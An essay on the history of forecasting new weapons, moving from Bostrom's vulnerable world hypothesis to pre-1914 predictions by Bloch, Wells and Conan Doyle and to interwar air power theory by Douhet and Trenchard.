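# Forecasting Unknown Weapons: What the Record on Air Power and Nuclear Weapons Shows

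## What is a "black ball" technology, and what counts as foreseeing a weapon?

Weapons forecasting is the attempt to work out, before a weapon exists, what people will be able to build and what it will do in war. Armed forces have reason to try because weapons take so long to develop. A major programme takes about two decades to get from a concept to a first operational system, and the underlying science often takes ten years more, according to *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018). Armed forces setting a research budget today are in effect guessing what they will need in the wars of the 2050s.

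The record of such bets is uneven. In the first half of the twentieth century, forecasters expected aircraft, submarines, poison gas and armoured vehicles, but often misjudged what these weapons would do. But nobody had a workable account of a nuclear weapon until December 1938, when chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. Less than seven years later, the United States used fission bombs to destroy two Japanese cities.

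If that could happen once, it could presumably happen again, and the next surprise might be worse. The EA Forum's *Vulnerable world hypothesis* entry traces an early version of this worry to a 1945 speech by the philosopher Bertrand Russell in the House of Lords. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the first precise version in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019).

### The urn

Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from a giant urn, where each ball is an idea, a discovery or an invention. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and the rest have been shades of grey, meaning moderately harmful or a mixed blessing. A black ball is a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". In the simplest version of the picture, nobody can tell a ball's colour before it is out, and nobody can put a ball back because, Bostrom writes,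 "we can invent but we cannot un-invent". He thinks humanity has not drawn a black ball so far, and he attributes this to luck rather than care.

The words "that invents it" exclude cases like European ships and weapons. These were something like a black ball for many indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia, but the societies that invented them benefited.

More surprisingly, nuclear weapons count as grey. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, so only a handful of states have ever had one. If a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough, as in Bostrom's "easy nukes" thought experiment, a bomb with the same explosive power would have been a black ball. The colour of a ball therefore depends at least as much on who can get the technology and what reasons they have to use it as on its explosive power.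 A technology that only great powers can afford might still be black if striking first with it brought a large advantage. So might one that gave billions of people a small incentive to do a little damage each, or one with a hidden danger that became apparent only when it was first used. Bostrom also counts ideologies and institutional designs as technologies, so weapons are only some of the balls in the urn.

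### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Loosely, the hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. Bostrom's exact version is more careful. If technological development continues, it will at some point produce a set of capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely". The exception is a civilisation that has sufficiently left what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition, a world order with three features:

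1. States have limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or a small group to break the law, even in ways that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
2. There is limited capacity for global governance. No reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems or protects global commons, particularly where vital national security interests are at stake.
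3. Motives are diverse. Many people and states act from perceived self-interest, and a few actors, "the apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as the death of 15% of the world's population, a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts longer than a decade, or anything at least as bad. Fifteen per cent is about 1.2 billion people today. As a share of population, it is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the 1918 influenza. A repeat of the Second World War would therefore not qualify, and neither would a repeat of the Great Depression, when world GDP fell by an estimated 15% or less. The threshold is still well short of extinction. Bostrom chose it because he wanted harm bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to the drastic remedies he considers, which are far stronger policing and global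 governance. As a result, his terms differ slightly, because a black ball by definition destroys its inventors, while the vulnerable world hypothesis requires only that they suffer devastation.

The hypothesis does not imply that civilisation is doomed, since the world might change in time. It also sets no date, which makes it very hard to refute, because even a thousand safe draws would not rule out a black ball later. Bostrom calls its truth an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) proposes a rough opposite, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that it is extremely unlikely that anyone will ever attain capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if policing and governance stay as weak as they are. Both hypotheses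 could be false, since a world with an even chance of drawing a black ball would be neither friendly in Nielsen's sense nor vulnerable in Bostrom's.

### The technology tree, and classes of weapon

Bostrom admits that the urn is misleading in one respect, because the balls do not come out in just any order. Some technologies have to exist before others can, so no society is likely to use both jet planes and flint axes. He suggests imagining the urn as "highly tubular", or the balls as tied together with elastic or having textures that give some clue to their colour.

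The technology tree is a better picture for this purpose. It orders possible technologies by which ones must exist before others can be built. Asterisk's *The Universal Tech Tree* traces the term to a 1980 board game, *Civilization*, and to the 1991 computer game that made it popular, in which players unlock each invention by acquiring its prerequisites. Real technologies also form this kind of structure, which mathematicians would call a directed acyclic graph. Every link runs from an earlier item to a later one, so no path loops back. The essay describes a historical tree with more than 1,550 technologies and 1,700 links, running from stone tools to robotaxis.

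A historical tree, however, is only a partial guide to the tree of possible technologies. One of its links runs from the Colt revolver to the movie camera, because an astronomer borrowed the revolving mechanism in 1874 to photograph Venus crossing the sun. But someone could surely have invented cinema without handguns, whereas designing a fission bomb required knowledge of fission. Forecasters need to identify necessary links like this for technologies that nobody has developed yet. The essay acknowledges that the historical tree cannot be extrapolated to the next big technology.

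A class of weapon is a group of weapons that share one source of destructive effect, such as chemical explosives or nuclear fission. By this definition, the bomber was not a new class, because it carried the kind of explosive that artillery already fired, though to places artillery could not reach. The atomic bomb that a bomber dropped on Hiroshima was a new class, because its energy came from fission. The hydrogen bomb is harder to classify. It gets much of its energy from fusing light atoms but needs a fission bomb to set it off, so one could reasonably count it as a new class or as a fission weapon.

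Knowledge of one class of weapon may not help with another. Admiral William Leahy, chief of staff of the American armed forces in 1945, was sure that the atomic bomb would never go off, and he said so "as an expert in explosives". As Nielsen points out, Leahy was no fool. He had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy and knew the navy's weapons well, but the atomic bomb worked on a different principle.

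Diplomats have used the idea of a new class of weapon before anyone could say what would belong to it. In 1975 the Soviet Union submitted a draft agreement to the United Nations under which states would promise not to develop or manufacture "new types of weapons of mass destruction".

### Five ways to be right or wrong

Whether H. G. Wells, a general or a committee foresaw a particular weapon is too coarse a question to answer, because a forecaster can be right about one aspect of a weapon and hopelessly wrong about the rest. It helps to separate five aspects: the idea of the weapon, the mechanism that makes it work, the date, how hard it is to build, and how it changes war. This division is a working way to compare cases rather than an established theory, and someone else might well choose different categories.

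The idea of a weapon is the easiest part to foresee. Anyone can write that a single bomb will one day flatten a city without saying how the bomb would work.

An idea for a weapon is hard to judge without knowing its mechanism. Without that knowledge, the Hiroshima bomb sounds absurd: two inert lumps of material, each small enough for one person to carry, are brought together very fast and destroy a city. Nielsen points out that one has to understand a great deal of physics before this becomes plausible. Even the people who build a weapon can get part of its mechanism wrong. Bostrom gives the example of Castle Bravo, an American test of an early hydrogen bomb in 1954. Its designers calculated a yield of 6 megatons, give or take 2, assuming that only one of the two forms of lithium in the fuel would contribute. Both contributed, and the yield was 15 megatons.

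To score a forecast's date, we have to decide when the technology arrived. Asterisk gives three dates for the light-emitting diode: 1927 for the first working version, 1962 for its reinvention by American companies and 1968 for the first practical displays. A forecast of 1960 would be 33 years too late by the first date but only two years too early by the second. For military technology, Kott and Perconti counted a system as having arrived if a technologically developed country had a prototype that had passed its qualification tests, or if someone was selling the system or using it, even experimentally. They sensibly did not require use in battle, since that also depends on whether a war breaks out. We also have to decide how much error to allow. One earlier study they review accepted an error of 30% of the forecast's time span, which is six years either way for a twenty-year forecast.

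How hard a weapon is to build determines who will have it, and therefore much of whether it is a black ball. A weapon's power doesn't show how hard it is to build. In a nuclear weapon, the fissile material is expensive even though energy itself is cheap. Nielsen calculates that the energy of a one-kiloton explosion would cost about $50,000 if bought as electricity, while the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost more than $20 billion in 2023 money.

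A weapon's effect on war depends partly on things other than the weapon itself. Many nuclear strategists believe that the Cold War became more stable by the mid-1960s because both superpowers could by then strike back after an attack, notably from submarines that the other side could not find. Bostrom asks what would have happened if submarines had been easy to track. The warheads would have been the same, but each side would have had a much stronger reason to fire first. So a forecaster could have predicted every technical detail of the bomb and still misjudged its effect on war by not knowing how hard submarines would be to find.

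The US National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) argues that a forecast is better judged by whether decision makers can act on it than by its accuracy. A forecast that leads to a better research budget is useful even if half of it turns out wrong. But it is hard to establish decades later which decisions a forecast improved, and decision makers can't act on a forecast to prepare for a weapon it leaves out.

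### Hit rate and coverage

Scoring a list of forecasts requires two numbers, because a list can include technologies that never appear and omit others that do. The hit rate is the share of forecast technologies that appeared. Coverage is the share of important technologies that someone had forecast before they appeared.

Suppose a panel of experts makes ten forecasts and eight come true, a hit rate of 80%. Over the same period five important weapons appear, and the panel had forecast only two of them, so its coverage is 40%. Its other six correct forecasts were of minor developments, such as a lighter radio or a better night sight. The three important weapons it missed are false negatives, technologies that appeared although the forecast did not include them. An army that relied on the panel would have had no warning of those three weapons, despite the panel's 80% hit rate.

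Weather forecasters use "hit rate" differently. In the training slides of UCAR (2018), an American consortium for atmospheric research, it means the share of actual events that someone had forecast, which this report calls coverage.

Accuracy alone is a poor measure of skill at forecasting rare events. In the 1880s the American meteorologist John Finley made 2,803 forecasts of whether a tornado would occur, and about 97% of them were correct. If he had forecast "no tornado" every time, 98% would have been correct. Someone who predicted every January that no new class of weapon would appear that year would also be right almost every year, but would be wrong in years like 1945, when the atomic bomb was first tested and used.

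Coverage is much harder to measure than hit rate. Measuring a hit rate requires the old list of predictions and some way to check it. Kott and Perconti took 81 statements about the military technology of 2020, mostly from the 1990s, and asked ten senior army scientists how far each had come true, with partial credit allowed. This is a reasonable way to measure a hit rate, but it could never count a weapon that none of the forecasters had imagined. Kott and Perconti also left out nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. To measure coverage, one has to start with the important weapons that did appear and look for earlier predictions of them. People will disagree about which weapons were important, but coverage can be measured, at least on a small scale. *Expert forecast and realized outcomes* compares a forecasting exercise on medical devices with what the industry had achieved five years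 later, and reports false negatives as well as false positives.

### Two claims to test

StrategyPage's *Murphy's Law* (2012), a column on a military news site, says that nearly all the major military technologies of the twentieth century were present by 1952. Its list includes ballistic missiles, radar and body armour. This comes close to the view that humanity already knows the important weapons and has only to refine them. But the column was written with hindsight about a century that was already over, and much of its list consists of new devices rather than new classes of weapon.

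The opposite view is that past surprises show more are coming, and that the worst may be among them. Bostrom and van der Merwe, in *How vulnerable is the world?*, warn that there might be little notice. In their example, researchers publish a new technique in synthetic biology, and two days later a blogger explains how anybody could use it for mass destruction. Nielsen imagines a planet with sands of magnesium and an atmosphere of carbon dioxide, where fire is essentially unknown. Its inhabitants would have no reason to suspect that a spark and a little oxygen could set the whole surface burning until they learned enough chemistry, and by then any of them could do it. The story shows that a civilisation could be exposed to such a danger without knowing it, but gives no reason to think that ours is.

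Neither view settles whether the world is vulnerable in Bostrom's sense. New classes of weapon might keep arriving and all turn out to be grey balls. Or humanity might already know every class and still draw a black ball, because somebody finds a cheap way to make a known weapon. The two views also need different evidence. A high hit rate doesn't show that the important weapons are already known, since the weapons in dispute are the ones missing from the lists. Inferring future surprises from past ones requires some reason to think that the urn still holds balls like the one drawn in 1938.

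## Which new weapons did soldiers and writers expect before 1914?

Between about 1880 and 1914, officers, journalists and novelists in Europe and America published many forecasts of the next big war. The First World War then tested these forecasts, some within weeks, so the period is unusually good for comparing professional forecasters with amateurs.

In *Tomorrow's Army*, the American military historian Antulio Echevarria (1998) mostly rejects the popular story that generals prepared for the last war while open-minded civilians saw the next one coming. His later book, *Imagining Future War* (2007), compares the two groups more exactly, according to the publisher's description on the website The Riddle of the Sands (*Echevarria, Antulio Joseph, Imagining Future War*). Officers predicted the near future well because they treated it as a set of tactical problems to solve, but they were much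 less successful with the long term. Amateurs, who did not have to solve such problems, were at times remarkably accurate about the more distant future.

### The deadly zone

The main tactical problem of the day was the "deadly zone", the ground in front of a defender that his fire made almost impossible to cross. Echevarria writes that by 1900 it was more than 800 metres deep, and that troops in close formation could not survive even at nearly three times that distance. Magazine rifles, machine guns, smokeless powder and quick-firing artillery had all helped to deepen it. The French 75 mm gun of 1897 had a recoil mechanism that let it fire 20 to 30 rounds a minute, and by 1905 every major European army had a comparable gun.

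Military writers correctly concluded from this that attacks over open ground would fail, armies would number a million men, and battles would resemble sieges. In an 1895 American magazine article discussed in the University of Houston's *Predicting Warcraft*, Fitzhugh Lee foresaw that heavy fire would make cavalry charges suicidal. He wrote that armies would "parry and fence like great swordsmen" and thrust only when the enemy rushed them. Primitive cars were already on sale, but Lee still expected horses to move troops behind the front.

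The officers' remedy was fire superiority. An attacker would concentrate every available gun and rifle on one stretch of the enemy's line until the defenders could no longer shoot back effectively. Meanwhile, small, loose groups of infantry would advance in short rushes from cover to cover, ready for a final assault. The infantry manuals of Britain, France, Germany and the United States all taught some version of this before the war.

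It failed because superior fire could at best win the front trench. There were more trenches behind it, and the attackers had to advance on foot over ground that their own shells had torn up, so the defenders could usually bring up reserves before the attack got through. An army needed some way of moving all the way through a deep defence. Echevarria argues that the theorists never fully developed one, partly because the money had gone to better guns.

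Officers had few chances to discover the mistake in peacetime. Their annual manoeuvres involved a few corps at most, with no live ammunition. The wars they could study were ambiguous, since in 1904–05 the Japanese had made many successful attacks on Russian positions when supported by enough heavy artillery and machine guns. Officers also had a motive for optimism, because if troops could not cross the deadly zone, war would become mere attrition, which officers regarded as a professional failure.

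Some serving officers seem not to have expected deadlock. Sixteen years after the Germans dug in during September 1914, Brigadier-General Spears recalled in his article *The War of the Future* that their decision to do so was "a complete surprise". Echevarria's evidence comes largely from manuals, journals and official histories, so it is a better guide to what military writers had worked out than to what the average officer believed. The two accounts are compatible, because someone who foresees a deadlock but trusts in a way to avoid it will still be surprised when it comes.

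### Ivan Bloch and the impossible war

The most famous amateur forecast of the deadlock came from Ivan (or Jean de) Bloch, a Warsaw banker who spent eight years on a six-volume study of future war. The English edition of the last volume, *The Future of War in Its Technical Economic and Political Relations*, opens with a long conversation between Bloch and the journalist W. T. Stead.

Bloch based his argument on arithmetic. A soldier could now fire twelve times as many shots a minute as in 1870. Bloch cited a calculation that 100 men in a trench would put 336 out of 400 attackers out of action while they crossed a fire zone only 300 yards wide, leaving 64 to storm the trench. He thought a successful attack would need to outnumber the defenders by at least eight to one. He therefore expected everybody to dig in, which would make the spade as indispensable as the rifle. Battles would last for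 days without a decision, and nobody could enter the thousand-pace belt of ground between the armies and live. More than ten million men would be under arms, and the war would become a contest of economic endurance that ended in famine, bankruptcy and "the break-up of the whole social organisation".

Charles Gannon, quoted on a web page about Bloch's *Modern weapons and modern war* (1900), calls Bloch's forecast an "almost flawless prevision" of the Western Front. That is fair as far as the stalemate is concerned, but the military held a similar view. Echevarria finds that Bloch's picture of the fighting differed little from that of military professionals, and Bloch had built it by reading their books and talking to officers. By Bloch's own account, a council of Russian military experts examined the study and recommended it for all staff officers. The one strong disagreement was over the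 bayonet, which Bloch considered obsolete.

Unlike the soldiers, Bloch concluded that great wars would therefore stop. "There will be no war in the future," he told Stead, because it was now clear that war meant suicide. When Stead pressed him, he said more carefully that nations could still start a great war, but none could win one by defeating its enemy on the battlefield, and even the victor would see its society break up. His original prediction was false. Military men of the time correctly objected that hatred, nationalism and religious zeal would go on causing wars regardless of such calculations.

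The careful version did better, though not as well as Bloch's admirers suggest. The war destroyed the Russian, German, Austro-Hungarian and Ottoman empires, but Britain and France came out of it with their governments intact, and the Allies eventually won on the battlefield. Bloch also expected commanders to give up frontal attacks for good after one or two terrible slaughters, but they kept ordering them for four years. He was sometimes far off on smaller points too. He expected rifles with a bore of only 3 mm, less than half the size that armies actually used. He also assured Stead that there is always plenty of powder and shot, but the main armies ran short of shells within months.

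### H. G. Wells: tanks, submarines and aeroplanes

The novelist H. G. Wells accepted the deadlock and asked what might end it. His *Anticipations* (1901) was a sincere forecast of the new century, with a chapter on war. He described a "vast duel all along the frontier" between concealed marksmen, with several lines of trenches behind them and a commander at a telephone exchange far to the rear. He also described a state that had turned its whole economy over to fighting.

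He badly underestimated how many soldiers would be needed, thinking that a few thousand skilled marksmen might hold a frontier. Richard Gatling had earlier made a similar error when he marketed his hand-cranked machine gun as a way to save money, arguing that two guns at $1,500 each could replace an infantry regiment that cost more than $150,000 a year. In practice, Echevarria observes, combat created demand for more of everything. The manufacturer Vickers supplied the British army with roughly 11 machine guns a year between 1904 and 1914, and by the end of 1918 the army had received nearly 250,000 from all sources.

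In *Anticipations*, Wells gave armoured vehicles only a passing mention and a rather hostile footnote. His "inductive reason" inclined him to expect "a sort of land ironclad", but he could picture only smashed wheels and crews shot as they ran from an overturned vehicle. He admitted that he detested slow, defensive machines.

Two years later Wells changed his mind, at least in fiction. In his short story *The Land Ironclads* (1903), an army of townsmen faces tough countrymen across a line of trenches. "And this is war!" a reporter complains. "No," a lieutenant replies, "it's Bloch." The reporter decides to write an article called "Is War Played Out?" Before dawn, the townsmen attack the trenches with fourteen or fifteen armoured machines, each 80 to 100 feet long, whose crews shoot the defenders through portholes. Each machine runs on eight pairs of "pedrail" wheels, about ten feet across,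 with flat feet round the rim to grip soft ground. The beaten officers are soon planning to defeat the machines with weapons they already have.

*A Summary and Analysis of 'The Land Ironclads' by H. G. Wells* (Tearle, 2025) notes that the story came out some thirteen years before the first tanks went into action. The University of Houston's remark that "no one saw tanks coming" is therefore wrong. Real tanks were far smaller than Wells's machines, ran on continuous tracks, and burned petrol instead of using steam. They also took much longer to matter. The land ironclads win their battle on the day they appear, while the war in France went on for two years after the first tank attack.

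The story also fits Echevarria's explanation slightly awkwardly. Wells was an amateur who made a good long-term forecast, but he made it by asking the same question as the officers, which was how to cross the deadly zone. Unlike them, he didn't need an answer that next year's budget could pay for.

Navies already had submarines in 1901, so Wells only had to judge their prospects. He wrote that he could not imagine one "doing anything but suffocate its crew and founder at sea". He expected foul air to demoralise the men and thought the boat would be practically blind. He compared firing a torpedo from it to shooting at a charging elephant after being blindfolded and spun round. He thought fast surface ships with rams would decide naval battles. He also thought the danger to merchant shipping was greatly exaggerated, because telegraphs would give away a raider's position and it would soon run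 out of coal. This was reasonable for surface raiders, but a submarine, which he had already dismissed, can hide after each attack.

**Aeroplanes.** Wells wrote that a successful aeroplane would have flown "long before the year A.D. 2000, and very probably before 1950". The forecast was correct but very loose, since it gave only a latest date and the Wright brothers flew in December 1903, 46 years earlier. Secondary accounts disagree about it. Echevarria says that Wells declared in 1902 that aeroplanes "would not fly until about 1950", and counts this as a failure. Zenko, in *Predicting Future War*, lists the same forecast among Wells's best. Echevarria's reading has some basis, because a few lines after the forecast Wells set his imagined air battle over "the deadlocked marksmen of 1950".

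Echevarria's claim that Wells failed to see the potential of wireless also needs qualifying. Wells wrote that wireless telegraphy "opens wider and wider possibilities to the imagination", and he mentioned it among the reasons why commerce raiders would not last long. In his account of land war, however, balloonists signal with little flags.

The five aspects of a forecast give Wells quite different scores for the three weapons:

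| | Armoured vehicle (1903) | Submarine (1901) | Aeroplane (1901) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | Right | Already in existence | Right, though others were already trying to build one |
| Mechanism | Right on armour and crossing rough ground, wrong on steam and wheels | Wrong: he thought it blind and barely habitable | Mostly wrong: he pictured winged gasbags that fought by ramming |
| Date | None given | None given | Right but very loose |
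| Difficulty | Right that an industrial state could build it | Overrated | Overrated |
| Effect on war | Right in kind, exaggerated in speed | Wrong | Largely right on scouting and bombing |

Several of these entries are debatable. A short story doesn't have to give dates, and Wells might have objected to being judged on the engine. But he did predict the tank and dismiss the submarine within about two years.

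### Conan Doyle's submarine blockade

Arthur Conan Doyle made the opposite judgement about submarines. His story "Danger!" appeared in the *Strand Magazine* in July 1914, a month before Britain went to war. In it, the small country of Norland faces a British ultimatum and sends eight submarines to sink merchant ships carrying food to Britain. *Danger! Conan Doyle and the Submarine* (Price, 1996) describes how the commander, Captain Sirius, tracks his progress by the price of wheat, which rises from 35 shillings to 52 in the first days and later to 66. Sirius sinks neutral ships too. After 33 days Britain is starving and makes peace.

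The magazine printed experts' opinions beside the story, and the Weekly Dispatch's *Stolen Blockade Plan* (1915) gave eight of them, five by admirals. These opinions were more mixed than later retellings suggest. Admiral Sir William Kennedy thought a few daring submarine commanders "might do a lot of damage" before the navy wiped them out. Admiral Sir Edward Seymour conceded that with very good luck submarines might do what the story described. Admiral Sir Compton Domvile doubted they could stay at sea that long without refuelling, and Admiral W. H. Henderson said the job would take many more submarines.

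The objection that proved most wrong was about how nations would behave. Admiral Penrose-Fitzgerald did not think "any civilised nation will torpedo unarmed and defenceless merchant ships", and Henderson thought that no nation would permit the sinking of neutral vessels. In February 1915 Germany announced that it would destroy British merchant ships in British waters, and three months later a German submarine sank the liner *Lusitania*, killing almost 1,200 people. Germany then restricted its attacks, but in February 1917 it resumed them on all merchant ships bound for Britain. The BBC's *Arthur Conan Doyle's eerie vision of the future of war* reports that German submarines sank more than 1.8 million tons of shipping in the three months to the end of April, and that some estimates gave Britain only a few weeks' worth of food.

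The historian Duncan Redford told the BBC that events proved Conan Doyle right and the admirals wrong. That is true of the main point, whether an enemy would try to starve Britain with submarines. The admirals have a better case on how hard it would be. Eight submarines could not have starved Britain in a month. Germany used far more over a much longer period and still failed, because Britain began to sail its merchant ships in protected convoys. Conan Doyle had instead proposed a Channel tunnel and more home-grown food.

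He didn't fully believe the story. In a magazine article of February 1913, which Price quotes, he could not imagine that submarines would cut off Britain's supplies "entirely, or even to a very large extent", though he expected prices to rise considerably. In February 1915 he told the Weekly Dispatch that the German blockade would be "murderous and unscrupulous but futile". He said the real danger would have come if the war had started five years later, but it came two years after he spoke.

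### Bans on gas and on bombs from balloons

The admirals' faith in civilised conduct had some basis in law, because governments had already tried to ban certain weapons before anyone could use them on a large scale. In 1899 delegates from 26 countries met at The Hague at Russia's invitation. Hawkins (1986) writes in *Captain Mahan, Admiral Fisher and Arms Control at the Hague, 1899* that Russia aimed to stop the continual growth of armaments rather than to disarm.

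The Hague Peace Conference's *Declaration (IV,1), to Prohibit, for the Term of Five Years, the Launching* barred the signatories for five years from bombing one another from balloons "or by other new methods of a similar nature". The last phrase was broad enough to include aeroplanes, four years before the first one flew. The conference's *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* prohibited, with no time limit, the use of projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. Both declarations bound the signatories only in wars among themselves, and lapsed if a country that had not signed joined in.

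In April 1915 the German army attacked with chlorine at Ypres. It released the gas from cylinders and let the wind carry it, without firing a projectile. The diplomats had foreseen the weapon but expected projectiles to deliver it. Wells had already seen how easily an army could get round such rules. In *Anticipations* he has aeroplanes drop explosives on the enemy's rear, and adds in a footnote that "in deference to the Rules of War" the aeroplanes might instead fire the explosives from very weak guns.

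The declarations are good evidence that governments had thought of bombing and gas warfare. They are little help in judging whether anyone understood what these weapons would do, because delegates could easily give up a weapon they did not have or did not expect much from. The fear of poison was also very old. *Early Regulation of Chemical Weapons* describes an earlier international declaration, drafted in Brussels in 1874, that forbade "poison or poisoned weapons" but never came into force.

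### The weapons that never came

The record so far looks impressive because it consists mostly of forecasts that people remember for having come true. Magazines of the period were full of other forecasts. Echevarria lists dynamite cruisers, electric rifles, compressed-air carbines, mobile armoured artillery bases, flying fortifications, underwater sleds, protective fogs, exotic chemicals, exotic diseases, corrosive dewdrops, "human mind-benders" and psychic mediums who could disrupt the enemy's brains.

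Of these twelve, three had clear counterparts by 1918: armoured vehicles with guns, smoke screens and poison gas. Heavy bombers might count as a loose match for the flying fortifications. Echevarria presumably chose the items for their strangeness, so the list can't show how often such predictions came true. But it does suggest how many ideas a reader in 1910 would have had to sift through. Echevarria notes that many of the ideas were too far ahead of their time to help officers who feared a general war within two or three years.

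Between them, forecasters had predicted almost every weapon that mattered in the First World War, but no army could have acted on all their predictions at once. To prepare correctly, a government in 1913 would have had to believe Wells about armoured vehicles, believe Conan Doyle rather than Wells about submarines, and ignore predictions of corrosive dewdrops.

Most of the successful predictions also involved existing classes of weapon. The tank, the submarine and the bomber brought bullets and chemical explosives to new places. Gas was the main exception, though its makers used poisons that chemists already knew. Writers were mostly wrong when they predicted more exotic weapons, such as electric rifles or psychic attack. Wells kept making predictions, including fleets of airships in *The War in the Air* (1908) and atomic bombs in *The World Set Free* (1914).

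## Was air power foreseen?

By 1903 writers had imagined flying machines so often that nobody deserves much credit for the idea. Wells had described aeroplanes over a deadlocked front in *Anticipations*, and diplomats at The Hague had banned bombing from balloons. The open questions were whether a heavier-than-air machine could fly at all, whether an army could use one, and what its bombs would do to a city or a fleet. Well-informed people were badly wrong about each of these. At first they underestimated aircraft. Between the wars they greatly overestimated what bombers would do to cities, while most admirals still underestimated what they would do at sea.

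### Newcomb's proof and the army's £2,500

The American astronomer Simon Newcomb made the best-known scientific case against the aeroplane in *Is the Airship Coming?*, a magazine article of September 1901. He argued that doubling every dimension of a flying machine raises its weight eightfold but its wing area only fourfold, so each square metre of wing has to hold up twice as much. He concluded that the first machine to fly would be very small, "the handiwork of a watchmaker", and would carry nothing heavier than an insect. He thought a machine able to carry a man would require a new metal or a new force.

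Newcomb's geometry is correct, and it still matters to aircraft designers. But a wing's lift grows with the square of its speed, so a machine with doubled dimensions can carry its extra weight by flying about 41% faster. That takes more engine power for each kilogram of aircraft. Newcomb was thinking of steam engines, while petrol engines were getting lighter every year. He also pictured wings made of stiff metal sheet, whereas the Wright brothers used cloth on a wooden frame. He showed that flight was hard with the materials he considered, and concluded that it was impossible without a discovery.

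He returned to the subject on 22 October 1903, eight weeks before the Wrights flew. He asked how the pilot of a machine moving at several hundred feet per second could land, since "once he stops he falls a dead mass" (reprinted in Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts*, 2024). The Wrights' machine flew at about 45 feet per second, and they had already practised landing with gliders.

Newcomb's broader argument is better than his reputation suggests. He thought that progress rarely comes on problems people have wanted to solve for centuries, and he expected the twentieth century to advance "along lines that no one can anticipate". That was a fair description of what physicists were about to do, but the aeroplane was a poor example of a problem that would remain unsolved.

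The British government doubted aeroplanes even after they had flown. In January 1909 the Committee of Imperial Defence, its main advisory body on war, received a report on aerial navigation. *Military Aviation in Britain pre 1909*, a web history, quotes the report as recommending £35,000 for a naval airship and £10,000 for the army's continuing experiments. The committee cut the army's £2,500 aeroplane budget because its members were not convinced that aeroplanes had a future, according to the RAF Museum's *British military aviation 1862-1912*.

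The war secretary, Richard Haldane, defended this policy in Parliament on 2 August, eight days after Louis Blériot had flown across the Channel. Even with 200 of the best aeroplanes then available, he said, the army would "not be one bit further on" (Hansard, 1909). He argued that a pilot who flew high might find a bank of mist between himself and the enemy, while one who flew low would be sitting on something like a bicycle seat above a battalion of marksmen. He added that taking off and landing were difficult. Haldane expected aeroplanes to achieve great results eventually, but he thought airships were much nearer to being useful.

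This was a reasonable account of the aeroplanes of 1909, but he misjudged how fast they would improve. By 1911 Field Marshal Sir William Nicholson, who had sat on the committee, was writing that "we cannot afford to delay the matter". The army formed an Air Battalion that April. The navy's large airship broke up in September without ever having flown. The misjudgement had delayed Britain by about two years, which left three before the war.

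In *The War in the Air* (1908), Wells went much further than any government had. A German airship fleet crosses the Atlantic, helps to destroy the American battle fleet and bombs New York. The city's leaders surrender, but its people keep fighting. The airships carry too few men to occupy the city, so the Germans can only destroy more of it. The war spreads until it has ruined every industrial country. Wells chose the wrong type of aircraft and exaggerated the outcome, but he saw that an air fleet could wreck a city without being able to control it, which several professional airmen later failed to see.

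### Douhet's arithmetic

Forecasters could draw on actual bombing raids from the First World War. *Air raid casualties in the First World War* (2015) records that twenty German Gotha bombers attacked London on 13 June 1917, killing 162 people and injuring 432. Air raids on Britain killed 1,413 people over the whole war.

Giulio Douhet, an Italian officer, had by then proposed a force of 500 bombers that would drop 125 tons a day on Austrian or German targets. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, a military court sentenced him to a year in prison in 1916 after he wrote scathing letters about the Italian army. *The Command of the Air* (Douhet, 1921) set out the most influential theory of bombing between the wars.

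He assumed that 100 kilograms of explosive, incendiary or gas would destroy everything within 25 metres. A circle 500 metres across has a hundred times that area, so destroying it would take 10 tons of these materials, plus another 10 tons for the metal casings. Ten aircraft carrying two tons each could destroy the circle in one attack. An air force of 1,000 bombers would have a hundred such squadrons and could destroy fifty targets a day by sending out half of them. The explosives would knock buildings down, the incendiaries would set fire to them and the gas would keep firefighters away.

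The calculation works only if the bombs fall in a perfect pattern. If a hundred bombs land at random inside the circle, the areas they destroy overlap, and about 37% of the circle is untouched. In practice, many would miss the circle. Douhet admitted that bombing could not be as accurate as artillery, but thought this unimportant because the targets would be large.

His second argument was that nobody could defend against such a force. If an enemy can strike any of twenty cities with his whole fleet, a defender who doesn't know which city is next has to station an equal fleet at each, which takes twenty times the attacker's strength. He thought that fighters on the ground could seldom take off in time and that anti-aircraft guns rarely hit aircraft. The only defence, in his view, was to destroy the enemy's aircraft on their airfields first. This reasoning is sound as long as the defender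 has no warning. A defender who can detect the bombers from far enough away can protect many cities with one fighter force.

The last step in Douhet's argument was psychological. He wrote that an infantry regiment might fight on after losing two-thirds of its men, but factory workers would scatter as soon as they saw one machine shop destroyed. He also thought that speed multiplied the effect, so that a quarter of the destruction of the First World War would have decided the war if inflicted in eight days. He concluded that a strong air force could make an unprepared enemy collapse completely "in a very few days". It is hard to excuse this forecast as merely early, because he was writing about aircraft that already existed in 1921.

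### Trenchard, Baldwin and the fear of panic

Hugh Trenchard, who commanded Britain's long-range bombers in 1918 and ran the Royal Air Force (RAF) for most of the 1920s, put even more weight on morale than Douhet did. In his final dispatch on the 1918 campaign, he wrote that the moral effect of bombing, meaning its effect on people's will, exceeded the material effect by twenty to one. It is not clear how he could have measured this ratio, since fear and physical damage have no common unit. But the claim was useful to a small air force that had done little physical damage and had to justify its existence.

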